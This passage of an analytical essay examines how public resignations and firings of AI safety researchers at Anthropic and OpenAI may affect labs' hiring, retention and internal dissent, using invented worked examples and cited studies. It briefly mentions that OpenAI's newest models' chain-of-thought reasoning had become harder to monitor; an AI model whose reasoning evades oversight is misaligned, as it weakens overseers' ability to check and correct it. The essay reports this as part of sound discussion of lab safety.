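| 2% | 600 | 420 | 300 |
| 1% | 300 | 210 | 150 |
| 0.5% | 150 | 105 | 75 |

A lab's hiring position depends on how many qualified people would accept a job compared with how many jobs there are, so the total of 50,000 applicants hardly matters. If 5% of 10,000 applicants were qualified, a lab would have 500 qualified applicants, the same number as if 1% of 50,000 were.

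A resignation can harm a lab's hiring even if the lab still fills every post. Suppose 300 qualified people are available, and the lab can rank them and would have hired the best 200. If the resignation deters 30% of the 300 at random, 140 of those 200 are left, and the lab has to fill the other 60 posts with people it would otherwise have rejected. These replacements are still qualified, so the harm depends on how much better the top candidates are than they are.

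The model also leaves out other labs. Jacob Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of irresponsibility, which gave candidates little reason to prefer one to the other. If every lab lost the same share of its candidates, none would fall behind its rivals, and each would feel less pressure to change than if it alone had lost candidates.

### Headcount, retention and applications

Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, a net gain of just over 200 people a month. The headcounts come from the company's filing for its share sale, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to a CNBC report cited in a recruitment company's *AI Talent Benefits & Compensation Guide 2026*.

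A lab's past growth is weak evidence that it could lose a third of its candidates without trouble. Companies with a severe shortage of qualified applicants could not easily have grown this fast, but a lab that keeps growing needs more qualified people every year and has already hired many of those who were keen to join.

Nobody outside the labs can put real numbers into the model. Leon Staff, a recruitment blog, says Anthropic doesn't publish acceptance rates and guesses that it takes fewer than 1% of applicants for research jobs. Even an official rate would only partly show how many applicants qualify, because a lab with few openings might reject thousands of people who could do the work. The labs also don't publish how often people accept their offers.

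Outsiders know a little more about retention. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, tracks the careers of hundreds of millions of people to help its portfolio companies hire. It found that Anthropic had kept 80% of its hires, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64% (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). The figures are the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later (TechRepublic, *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*). If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic was losing about 11% of these hires a year and OpenAI about 18%.

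SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire's researchers said some of this was to be expected, because Anthropic was the fashionable newcomer and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff.

Zeki Data, a British company, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Anthropic hired 22 such people in 2025 for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

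Fast growth raises these ratios, so they may make Anthropic look much better at keeping people than it is. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic since 2022 and 27% a year at DeepMind. If two labs each start with 1,000 researchers and lose 100 in a year, they lose the same share of their staff. But the lab that grows by 152% has to hire 1,620 people, about 16 for each departure, while the lab that grows by 27% has to hire 370, fewer than 4 for each departure.

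### Before and after September 2026

Nobody has published a comparison of applications, accepted offers or retention at any frontier lab before and after Coxon's resignation, so there is no direct evidence on whether it hurt hiring.

The available figures can't show whether Coxon's resignation affected hiring or retention. SignalFire's retention data stop in 2025 and Zeki compiled its data in August 2026, so both predate the resignation. Anthropic's figure of 5,300 employees dates from three weeks after Coxon's post, but most people who had started work by then must have accepted their offers before the post. The *AI Talent Benefits & Compensation Guide 2026* cites an average of 114 days to fill a specialised AI job with a base salary below $200,000, and says senior research posts can take much longer. At that pace, a search that began on the day of the resignation would end on 31 December.

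The most useful measure would be how people with offers from several companies chose between them before and after September. Labs usually know this because candidates tell recruiters where else they have offers. If acceptance rates fell at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at companies Coxon hadn't criticised, that would be fairly good evidence that he had put people off.

Even that comparison will be hard to interpret, because Anthropic went public in November. Nolan had listed shares in companies that were not yet public as one of the attractions drawing researchers away from DeepMind. New recruits can no longer get shares before the public sale, but the shares they now receive are easier to sell. Either change could affect hiring alongside any lasting effect of the resignation.

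The share sale has also become part of the argument about reputation. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories included prominent scientists. A day later Anthropic went ahead with a record sale that raised $81 billion. Fore reports that by the end of the month the shares were more than 26% above their initial price.

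That is good evidence that the statement didn't frighten investors away, but we can infer very little about recruitment from it. An investor can buy shares without spending years working on the company's project or having to defend it to friends. Investors might also welcome what worries a cautious researcher, such as the quick release of new models.

Capital affects hiring indirectly, since a rich company can pay more. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the sale, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company was spending more than that amount per employee each month. Much of it was probably shares, not salary. EconoTimes gives personnel costs of $3.15 billion for the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.29 billion. If Coxon's warning had forced Anthropic to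 pay everyone 10% more, the extra cost would have been about 2% of revenue.

Having to pay higher salaries would barely affect a lab like this. A bad reputation can seriously hurt it only where money can't fill the jobs, because too few qualified people exist or because they won't join at any salary. How likely that is varies a great deal by job.

### Senior researchers

The model of 50,000 applicants doesn't fit senior researchers well, because labs usually approach them instead of waiting for applications. Zeki's figure of 20,900 gives a rough idea of how many people work in research and advanced engineering at large AI companies, but only a small fraction of them could lead the training of a frontier model. The Brookings commentary's estimate of 100 people was already old when it appeared, but the real number may still be closer to 100 than to 20,900.

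Pay is the clearest sign that qualified researchers are scarce. Nolan reported in 2025 that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year. OpenAI reportedly offered bonuses of more than $2 million and additional shares worth $20 million or more to stop people leaving for Ilya Sutskever's new company. DeepMind was reportedly paying some researchers to do nothing for six to twelve months so that they couldn't immediately join a competitor. Companies would be unlikely to spend this much if equally good people were easy to find. But some of the money may be meant to keep researchers' knowledge from rivals, which would make pay an imperfect measure of how hard they are to replace.

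Deterring candidates should do the most damage when the pool is this small. If a lab wants to hire ten people and only fifteen in the world are qualified, losing six of them is a serious problem, however many graduates apply. Some of these researchers are also rich enough to turn down any offer they have moral doubts about.

A viral post is unlikely to deter many senior researchers. They know people at every lab and have been hearing about the risks for years, so they probably learned little from a post that shocked the public. Coxon's charges may have mattered more to people who had only seen these companies from outside.

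The recent losses at DeepMind had other causes. Current and former employees told Nolan about rivals' large cash offers, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Zeki's researchers also suspect that stricter rules on publishing papers made DeepMind less attractive. So a lab's reputation as a place to do research can affect who it attracts, even if its reputation for safety doesn't.

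DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% to under 19% in about three years. In the year before August 2026, 60% of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. This was bad for the company, but it did little to slow the development of frontier AI, which is what people like Coxon care about.

### Ordinary engineers

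Most of the people a lab hires are not famous researchers. BestHub's *What Types of Engineers Anthropic Hires*, an unofficial analysis of 1,680 résumés, found that about 40% of the company's engineers worked on infrastructure, the computing systems that AI training and products run on, while only 28% had job titles in machine learning. According to Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of its technical staff had no machine-learning experience before they joined. The company can therefore recruit good engineers from banks, retailers or other software companies.

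Those engineers have fewer jobs to move to than they did a few years ago. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) found that twelve large technology companies were hiring 25% fewer people than in 2019. Across the industry, the number of experienced candidates per opening was the highest in a decade. Human resources and recruiting staff make up 9.2% of the workforce at six frontier labs, a higher share than at the large technology companies.

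Candidates are also eager enough to spend money on preparation. In August 2026 Mills reported that some people were paying thousands of dollars for coaching before an interview at Anthropic. One coach reasoned that a salary $200,000 higher justified the expense. The counterargument that a lost applicant makes no difference is probably right for posts like these. Anthropic could lose many qualified engineering applicants before it had trouble filling posts, unless the warning also deterred most of the candidates Anthropic rated highest.

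Losing students' interest would matter even less at first. BestHub found that Anthropic's engineers had a median of 12.2 years' experience before joining, and that only 50 of the 1,680 engineers had less than three. If computer science students across the country swore never to work for Anthropic, applications might collapse while hiring barely changed. Hiring would suffer years later, when those students had the experience Anthropic looks for.

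### Safety specialists

Safety jobs are few, and many require unusual knowledge. In July 2026 Anthropic had 32 openings for people who would stop its systems from helping users build weapons or commit other crimes, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). One was for an analyst of radiological and nuclear dangers. There can't be many people who understand nuclear weapons, know enough about AI and want to work for a technology company.

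Alignment researchers have a more organised route into the field. MATS, a non-profit research fellowship, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, including members of Anthropic's alignment team. In summer 2023 it had 461 applicants for about 60 places, according to Longterm Wiki. By summer 2026 it was taking 120 fellows, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, and was about to start running three programmes a year. MATS nevertheless describes the reduction of AI risk as one of the world's "most urgent and talent-constrained challenges". It has an interest in saying so because its purpose is to train people, but the claim could be true even with many more applicants than places, since most applicants to a training programme are not yet qualified researchers.

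MATS applications don't yet show how people reacted to Coxon's resignation, because applications for the autumn programme closed on 7 June, three months before it. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* says that summer 2026 was the first time MATS reviewed applications centrally, so results from earlier years may not be comparable.

Even a sharp rise in applications after September would be ambiguous. MATS fellows can go on to work for a frontier lab, a government institute or an independent group such as Redwood Research. A warning like Coxon's might persuade more people to work on AI safety while discouraging them from doing it at Anthropic.

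Safety specialists are probably the most likely to take such a warning into account. Anthropic also tries to hire people who put safety before money. Mills writes that one applicant was asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. People who would be happy with that are likely to care whether the company is reckless. But they have also usually thought about the danger before applying, and many have decided that it is a reason to join.

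### What a lab loses when someone leaves

A worker's replaceability is how much of their contribution the next available person would supply. When a worker leaves, the lab loses the difference between the two people's contributions, plus any work left undone while the post is empty.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher produces 100 units of useful work a year and would have stayed for two more years. The lab takes four months to find a replacement, who produces 90 units a year. Over the two years, the lab gets 150 units instead of 200. About 33 of the 50 lost units come from the delay and about 17 from the replacement's lower output. If the researcher had produced 500 units a year and the best available replacement 100, the lab would lose about 833 of 1,000 units, mostly because it could not find anyone as good.

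This calculation assumes that the replacement was available and would not otherwise have worked at the lab. That is reasonable when a lab has more qualified candidates than posts. But a lab that is already short of people would have hired the replacement anyway, for another empty post. It therefore loses everything the departing researcher would have done, which is a much larger loss than when there are candidates to spare.

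*The Best and the Rest* (2012), by Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis, covers the performance of 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes in 198 samples. In 186 of the samples, individual results fitted a power law better than a bell curve, meaning that a few people achieved many times more than everyone else and most were below average. On a bell curve, most people would perform close to the average.

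This would mean that the typical resignation does a lab little harm, while a few do a great deal. But O'Boyle and Aguinis counted achievements such as papers in leading journals, awards and election wins, which are rare by design. James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett argued in 2014 that measures like these can produce a lopsided distribution even when underlying performance is less unequal. Work at a lab also depends heavily on teams and computing power, so it is hard to tell how much any one person contributed to a new model.

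Output counts also miss the help people give each other. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) examines what happened to the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. Sudden deaths are useful to study because, unlike resignations, they don't usually result from the work going badly. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The loss was largest for those working on similar ideas, which suggests they had relied on the dead scientist's thinking more than on that scientist's money or contacts.

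If 20 close colleagues each became 6% less productive, together they would lose more than one person's entire output. A lab that hired an equally productive stranger would not immediately recover this loss. But unlike someone who has died, a person who resigns can still publish ideas or talk to former colleagues, within the limits of confidentiality, and may take their knowledge to a competitor.

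Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen found a more hopeful result in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). After 452 eminent life scientists died, their collaborators published less in the field, but other scientists entered it and published more papers, which were especially likely to be highly cited. The eminent scientists had apparently discouraged newcomers, perhaps unintentionally. A departure from an AI lab might similarly make room for someone with better ideas, but the lab would need to already employ that person or hire them, because outsiders can't work on its unpublished models.

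Little is publicly known about how hard Coxon was to replace. Few people have his experience of pretraining, but he had little time at Anthropic to become important to his colleagues. Any major harm to Anthropic more likely came from what he wrote than from the loss of his work.

### Who a warning attracts, and who it puts off

A warning can also bring in applicants. Coxon told a huge audience that Anthropic was building something powerful enough to end the world, and some ambitious people will have found that attractive. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn that AI could kill everyone, had done more than anyone to accelerate human-level AI. Altman said Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in it and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly joking at Yudkowsky's expense, but fear of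 AI has been a reason for people to found and join AI labs. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, reportedly because they were worried about safety.

More applications wouldn't necessarily mean better hiring. Suppose the publicity brings the lab with 50,000 applicants another 25,000, of whom only 0.1% qualify, while the warning deters 30% of the original qualified applicants. The lab would then have 375 qualified applicants instead of 500, and 225 acceptances instead of 300. Its applications would have risen by half, but the number of people it could hire would have fallen by a quarter. Record applications after a scandal are therefore not enough reason to think the scandal did no harm.

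Warnings may also change what kind of people join. Suppose 90 of the original 300 available people are especially cautious about AI, and a resignation puts off half of them and nobody else. The lab still has 255 people for its 200 posts, so it has no shortage and no reason to change course. But if it chooses among them without regard to caution, the cautious share of its new staff falls from 30% to about 18%.

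For someone who wants safer AI, this is the most worrying possibility, because the lab would build its models just as fast with fewer employees inclined to object. The worry depends on whether cautious employees have enough influence inside a lab to make it safer. Anthropic's interview question could reduce the problem if it identifies cautious people, because the company could then hire more of the cautious candidates who remain. Amodei has wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to a source who spoke to Mills.

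### AI that does the labs' work

All of this assumes that labs will keep needing similar numbers of people, and they may not. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026, AI agents directed by the company's employees worked six hours for every hour the employees did. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary of the study. An hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's, so these ratios don't show that AI does most of the useful work.

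The effect on junior staff is clearer. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study's finding that since early 2025, juniors have fallen from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires to 9%. The company tripled in size over the past year and hired more technical staff than before, so it didn't necessarily hire fewer juniors. If its technical hiring also tripled, the number of juniors hired would be unchanged. But according to a Chinese account of the study, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said in April that they had hired fewer people because of AI.

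Anthropic had reasons to emphasise these results. It published them weeks before its share sale, and it sells AI agents, so it benefits if investors believe that agents can replace staff. Researchers who spoke to the *Guardian* questioned the study's motives and framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). However, SignalFire found a similar move away from junior staff across the technology industry.

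For now, automation seems to weaken junior employees' bargaining power and strengthen that of the most experienced. In an interview relayed by The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Researchers who once needed a large team to run their experiments can now use Claude. Wilmers and colleagues similarly found that human attention had become the bottleneck, since somebody has to direct the agents and check their work. If one person supervises the work that ten used to do, losing that person may set a lab back more than before.

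Senior researchers may not keep that advantage. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to use AI to improve AI. The company says it must do this or lose to its rivals. If the plan succeeds, agents will take over more of the judgement that makes these researchers valuable, and a lab could keep going without people it once considered irreplaceable. Researchers who hope to slow a lab by refusing to work there probably have more power now than they will after it automates most of its research.

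## Morale, and who stays

A lab can hire easily and still lose the goodwill of its current staff. If a public resignation damages morale, the damage should appear in how many people leave, how much staff object internally, whether they would recommend the company to a friend, and how hard they work.

All of these signs are imperfect. People leave companies they like for better pay. Dissent can mean that staff are unhappy, but also that they think complaining will work, so sudden silence may be a worse sign. Companies often ask staff how likely they are to recommend their employer, but staff who doubt that the survey is anonymous may answer more positively than they feel. Effort is the hardest to judge, especially where AI agents do much of the work, because an engineer who has lost motivation can still produce work by leaving the agents running.

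Labs don't publish most of these figures, but three former OpenAI employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the company's staff signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition in July 2026. If OpenAI then had between 4,500 and 8,000 employees, that was 5% to 9% of them. The company's chief scientist also signed, so signing was hardly an act of defiance.

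### How colleagues may react

When someone resigns publicly, colleagues may leave too, feel freer to speak, or unite in defense of the company. These reactions would look very different from outside. If colleagues feel freer to speak, dissent rises but departures may not. If they unite in defense of the company, dissent falls, and a manager might conclude that morale has improved.

The best-documented reaction to Jacob Coxon's post was that colleagues spoke up. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks voiced the same fears in reply, though they might have done so eventually without it.

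Some older evidence suggests that people can become more committed when colleagues leave. In *When Friends Leave* (1985), David Krackhardt and Lyman Porter followed fast-food workers and found that those whose friends had quit tended to become more satisfied and committed. One possible reason is that people who stay need to justify that choice to themselves. A researcher who owns a lot of company shares may feel that need more strongly than a restaurant worker does.

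Some people may not react at all when a colleague resigns. Coxon told *Time*, in a passage Bengio quotes, that there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Someone who feels this way already believes the warning and has decided it doesn't change what they should do, so another colleague quitting gives them little reason to reconsider.

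### Whether quitting is contagious

The best-known study of whether quitting spreads is *Turnover Contagion* (2009), by Felps, Mitchell and colleagues. They argued that people look to their coworkers when deciding whether to leave, because changing jobs is risky and the right choice is unclear. Watching a colleague update a résumé or go to an interview makes leaving seem more normal and feasible.

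They tested this on 8,663 employees in 1,037 departments of an American hospitality firm that ran golf courses, clubs and resorts, and on 234 employees in 45 branches of a Midwestern bank. Both groups filled in a survey on their "job embeddedness", which covers how well people fit their job and community, how many ties they have there, and what they would give up by leaving. The researchers then recorded who quit over the next 18 months at the hospitality firm and the next two years at the bank.

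People were less likely to quit when their coworkers were more embedded, even after the researchers controlled for each person's own embeddedness, job satisfaction, commitment, age and length of service, and for local unemployment. At the hospitality firm, the yearly chance of quitting was 8.5% rather than 15.4% when coworkers' embeddedness was one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between an average department and one more embedded than five in six). At the bank, it was 4.2% rather than 12.9%. The researchers also asked the bank's employees about job hunting. After accounting for coworkers' job hunting, they no longer found a statistically significant link between coworkers' embeddedness and quitting, which suggests that the tendency to quit spread through job hunting.

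Felps and colleagues admit that they measured contagion only indirectly, since they didn't record what employees saw or heard coworkers do. They also left out some possible causes, such as the quality of leadership. A bad branch manager could make everyone look for another job at the same time, without any of them influencing the others. But a later review, *The turnover contagion process*, refers to "abundant evidence" that turnover leads to more turnover, so the basic finding doesn't depend on one study.

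The finding is harder to apply to a frontier lab. Bank staff mostly quit for better pay or to go back to school, without accusing the bank of endangering humanity. The study also measured general job hunting in a small workplace, not the effect of one dramatic exit. Felps and colleagues suspect that the bank results were stronger because branch staff saw each other constantly. By that reasoning, Coxon should have had the most influence on the people who sat near him in pretraining, and much less on the thousands of Anthropic employees who had never met him.

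Embeddedness is a reason to expect little contagion at Anthropic in September. Many of Coxon's colleagues would have lost a fortune by leaving before their shares vested, and unvested equity is the kind of sacrifice the survey asked about. That could change as more of their shares vest and they can sell them on the stock market. If so, a resignation letter in 2027 might persuade more colleagues to leave than Coxon's did, even if far fewer people outside the company read it.

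### Benton and Engels

Two more departures became news within three days of Coxon's post. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported on 11 September that Josh Engels was leaving Google DeepMind for independent safety research.

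Benton left before Coxon posted anything, so his departure can't have been contagion, though it looked like it. Coxon's post did bring forward Benton's letter. Benton writes that he had planned to explain his decision "at some point" and that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more immediately. Their departures probably had a common cause, since the two men worked at the same company and feared the same race. Benton thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

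Engels's timing is less clear. Engels had a new line of work arranged three days after a colleague at another company resigned, and had probably begun arranging it earlier, so coincidence or a shared cause is more likely than imitation. Anthropic hardly disputed the fear behind these exits, since Dario Amodei said he agreed with much of Coxon's warning.

Ordinary turnover makes any wave of departures hard to detect. If Anthropic's 5,300 employees left at the 11% a year that SignalFire's older figures imply, about 49 would go in a normal month. A one-third increase after Coxon's post would have added only about 16. Managers would notice that, but outsiders hear only about the few who announce their reasons. Reporters were also looking for such announcements after 8 September, so a departure like Benton's, which might have passed almost unnoticed in August, was treated as part of a trend.

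### The three researchers OpenAI fired

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when OpenAI asked it to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang, a program manager, helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

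The three fired employees gave different accounts of their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang said the company objected that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and had reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

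OpenAI rejected this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but about a breach of trust. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Korbak and colleagues don't deny that information left OpenAI. They write that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies on outside contact during the investigation. So Korbak could have been doing his job in good faith and still have broken a rule as the company understood it. But if the rules were that unclear, dismissal was harsh. Outsiders can't tell whether the punishment was proportionate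 without the evidence OpenAI collected.

Coxon's post is an unlikely cause, because the conduct in dispute seems to have grown out of the Hugging Face investigation, on which METR reported in late August. Public attention may have made OpenAI more nervous about leaks, but nothing in either side's account shows this. The attack on Hugging Face is a more plausible shared cause, because it alarmed researchers across the industry and brought OpenAI's safety staff into unusually close contact with outsiders.

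For morale, these firings may matter more than any of the resignations, because they show the remaining staff what might happen to them if they stay. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak", and that everyone was "left guessing where the line is". They have an obvious interest in this account, and they were no longer at the company to observe what they described. Their point about uncertainty is still strong, because if staff don't know which conversations with an evaluator are allowed, the cautious choice is to have none.

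That would make outside checks much weaker. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Sam Altman had promised to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to back out of that promise. They also asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Korbak had been investigating why that reasoning had become harder to monitor in OpenAI's newest models, so the firings removed someone working on one of the company's more urgent safety problems.

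### Robinson's resignation

Two days after news of the firings, David Robinson announced in *The Atlantic* that he had left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote that the company's "culture is broken" and later repeated the criticism to NPR (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

Robinson's criticism is more specific than Coxon's. Under what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. He argues that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that he gave the Hugging Face breach as an example. He wants AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant,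 where nobody would accept an accident as a way to learn what needs fixing. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he also thought the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little time for care.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Robinson, who never denied that the company fixes problems after finding them. A better answer would be that some problems can't be found without releasing a system, or that the failures so far have done little harm compared with what OpenAI learned from them. The second argument is harder to defend after Hugging Face.

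The firings probably didn't prompt Robinson's resignation, since a magazine essay usually takes more than two days to write and edit. Bot Mutiny found no reported link between the two events. Coxon's post came almost four weeks earlier and could have influenced him or made editors keener to publish him. But Robinson's reasons came from three and a half years of watching OpenAI launch products, so he would have had them without Coxon.

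He also said this made him one of the longest-serving people at the company. OpenAI has grown so fast that most of its staff can't remember how it handled earlier launches. Losing someone who remembers them probably harms internal debate more than losing a typical employee, because newcomers have less to compare current practice with.

Shaya Zarkesh later wrote a letter to former colleagues at Anthropic, which shows that people who leave a lab can still try to persuade those who stay. The later such a letter comes, the harder it is to attribute to Coxon's influence, since any of the firings, resignations and incidents in between could have helped prompt it.

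### When the worried leave

Suppose a team of 100 includes 30 people who object to how fast the lab is moving. If 15 of them leave, objectors make up 15 of the remaining 85, or about 18%, so the team as a whole is less worried even though nobody has changed their mind.

This selection problem is the same process that Albert Hirschman saw in Nigeria's railways. It affects everyday decisions as well as votes and petitions. If the lab picks five people at random for a project, the chance that none of them objects to the pace is 16% with the original team and 37% after the departures. More projects would then go ahead without anyone involved to question whether they should.

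The problem also makes morale look better than it is. Suppose everyone on the team except the objectors would recommend the lab as a place to work. If half of the objectors leave, the share who would recommend it rises from 70% to 82%. An executive could look at the survey and conclude that the unhappy period was over, even though nobody who stayed had become happier.

If the lab replaces the 15 people who left with hires who are as likely to object as the original team was, the share of objectors recovers only to about 20%. If news of the departures has put off cautious applicants and none of the replacements objects, the share falls to 15%.

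A public exit can also make the remaining objectors bolder. If only 10 of the original 30 had ever spoken up, and 12 of the remaining 15 now do, managers will hear from more people than before even though the number of objectors has halved. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic in September. But it depends on people feeling safe enough to speak, and if Korbak, Wang and Balesni are right about the mood at OpenAI, the firings there made the remaining objectors less willing to do so. A lab could then lose some of its objectors and hear less from the rest.

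### The dispute over leaving

On 8 October, the same day as the fired researchers' letter, Yoshua Bengio published his appeal to safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. Bengio quotes Coxon at length, and the appeal is the clearest sign of Coxon's influence on the debate among researchers. But Bengio had been warning about AI since ChatGPT appeared, and the year before the appeal he had founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design.

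He and the people who stay mostly agree about the danger but disagree about what one worried person should do. Bengio says no company or country is ready to build advanced AI safely. Hubinger, who has stayed, says Anthropic has no finished plan for aligning superintelligence.

Much depends on whether a lab would behave differently without the employee who leaves. Benton describes colleagues who fear that someone less conscientious would take their place. Bengio rejects the companies' version of this argument, that each must win the race because only it can be trusted, and also the claim that America must beat China. Those are good replies to a chief executive, but they don't quite answer an employee, who may agree that the race is unjustified but point out that it would continue without them. How easily a lab could replace someone varies widely by job. Bengio's case is stronger if many people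 leave together, because a lab can replace one alignment researcher far more easily than fifty.

Bengio says safety work inside the labs isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Some of it may even speed up a launch, since a better-behaved model is easier to sell. But safety work also has other purposes. Korbak could investigate why OpenAI's models had become harder to monitor because he had access to them, while an outsider would have had to wait for the company's permission. Neither side has measured whether this work reduces the danger more than it speeds up the lab.

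The two sides also make opposite assumptions about whether staff can change a lab by speaking up. People who stay assume that managers will sometimes listen, and OpenAI's staff did get Greg Brockman to drop a political donation. Bengio assumes that commercial pressure will win when it matters most. The October firings support him if the researchers' account is right, because a lab that can remove people for working closely with an evaluator can limit its staff's influence. If OpenAI's account is right, the firings are much weaker evidence. The three people with the most reason to tell their colleagues to leave instead called researchers inside OpenAI "a frontline defense" and urged them to keep holding the company to its mission.

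Bengio's case also depends on there being somewhere better to go. He reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work and that it plans to secure billions more. This is a lot for a non-profit, but Anthropic had more than 600 times as much on hand even before its share sale. Bengio is also recruiting, as he writes that LawZero and similar groups lack time and "people like you". This is a reason to read his argument with some caution, as it would be if a lab executive argued that the best safety work happens at labs, but it doesn't make him wrong.

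His most personal argument is about self-deception. He writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe his work was harmless. Someone with valuable shares, interesting problems and admired colleagues has strong reasons to make the same mistake. People at labs therefore have good reason to distrust their own arguments for staying, but this doesn't show that those arguments are false, because a person could stay for selfish reasons and still do more good there than anywhere else.

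Benton's choice lies between the two positions. He left the lab, but he hopes METR can show that independent checks are possible. However, METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited it in and someone like Korbak was there to answer its questions. If everyone who took safety seriously followed Bengio's advice, evaluators would have fewer people inside the labs to talk to.

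The advice to leave is therefore most persuasive for people like Coxon, whose work on pretraining made the models more capable and gave him little say over how the company tested them. It is least persuasive for people who investigate dangerous behaviour in unreleased models or help outsiders to do so. Bengio addresses his appeal to those who prioritise safety, many of whom do this second kind of work. If they are the main ones to leave, the labs will lose many of the people who check AI while keeping most of those who make it more powerful.

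## What researchers achieve from inside

Staying at a lab makes sense for a worried researcher only if people who stay can change something. They can try by advising governments, pressing their own employer, or making a public statement with staff from other companies. Advice works only if an official wants to take it. Pressure on an employer can work when no official is interested, but it may change nothing outside that company.

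### Advising governments

California has the clearest recent example of expert advice becoming law. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier AI. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. In June 2025 it recommended more openness about safety, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and independent assessment. According to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), Scott Wiener tailored SB 53 around the group's report. He also worked with Newsom's office and appealed directly to the big AI companies.

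SB 53 did not require independent assessment. State Senator Jerry McNerney took up that idea in SB 813, which sets standards for organisations that assess AI systems. McNerney said in a press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that the law put into effect one of the panel's main recommendations. The scheme is voluntary, though.

Coxon's post probably deserves little credit for SB 813. The panel had proposed the idea more than a year earlier, and the legislature had already passed the bill. Newsom did sign it the day after the post, on 9 September 2026, and McNerney mentioned that week's alarming news about AI.

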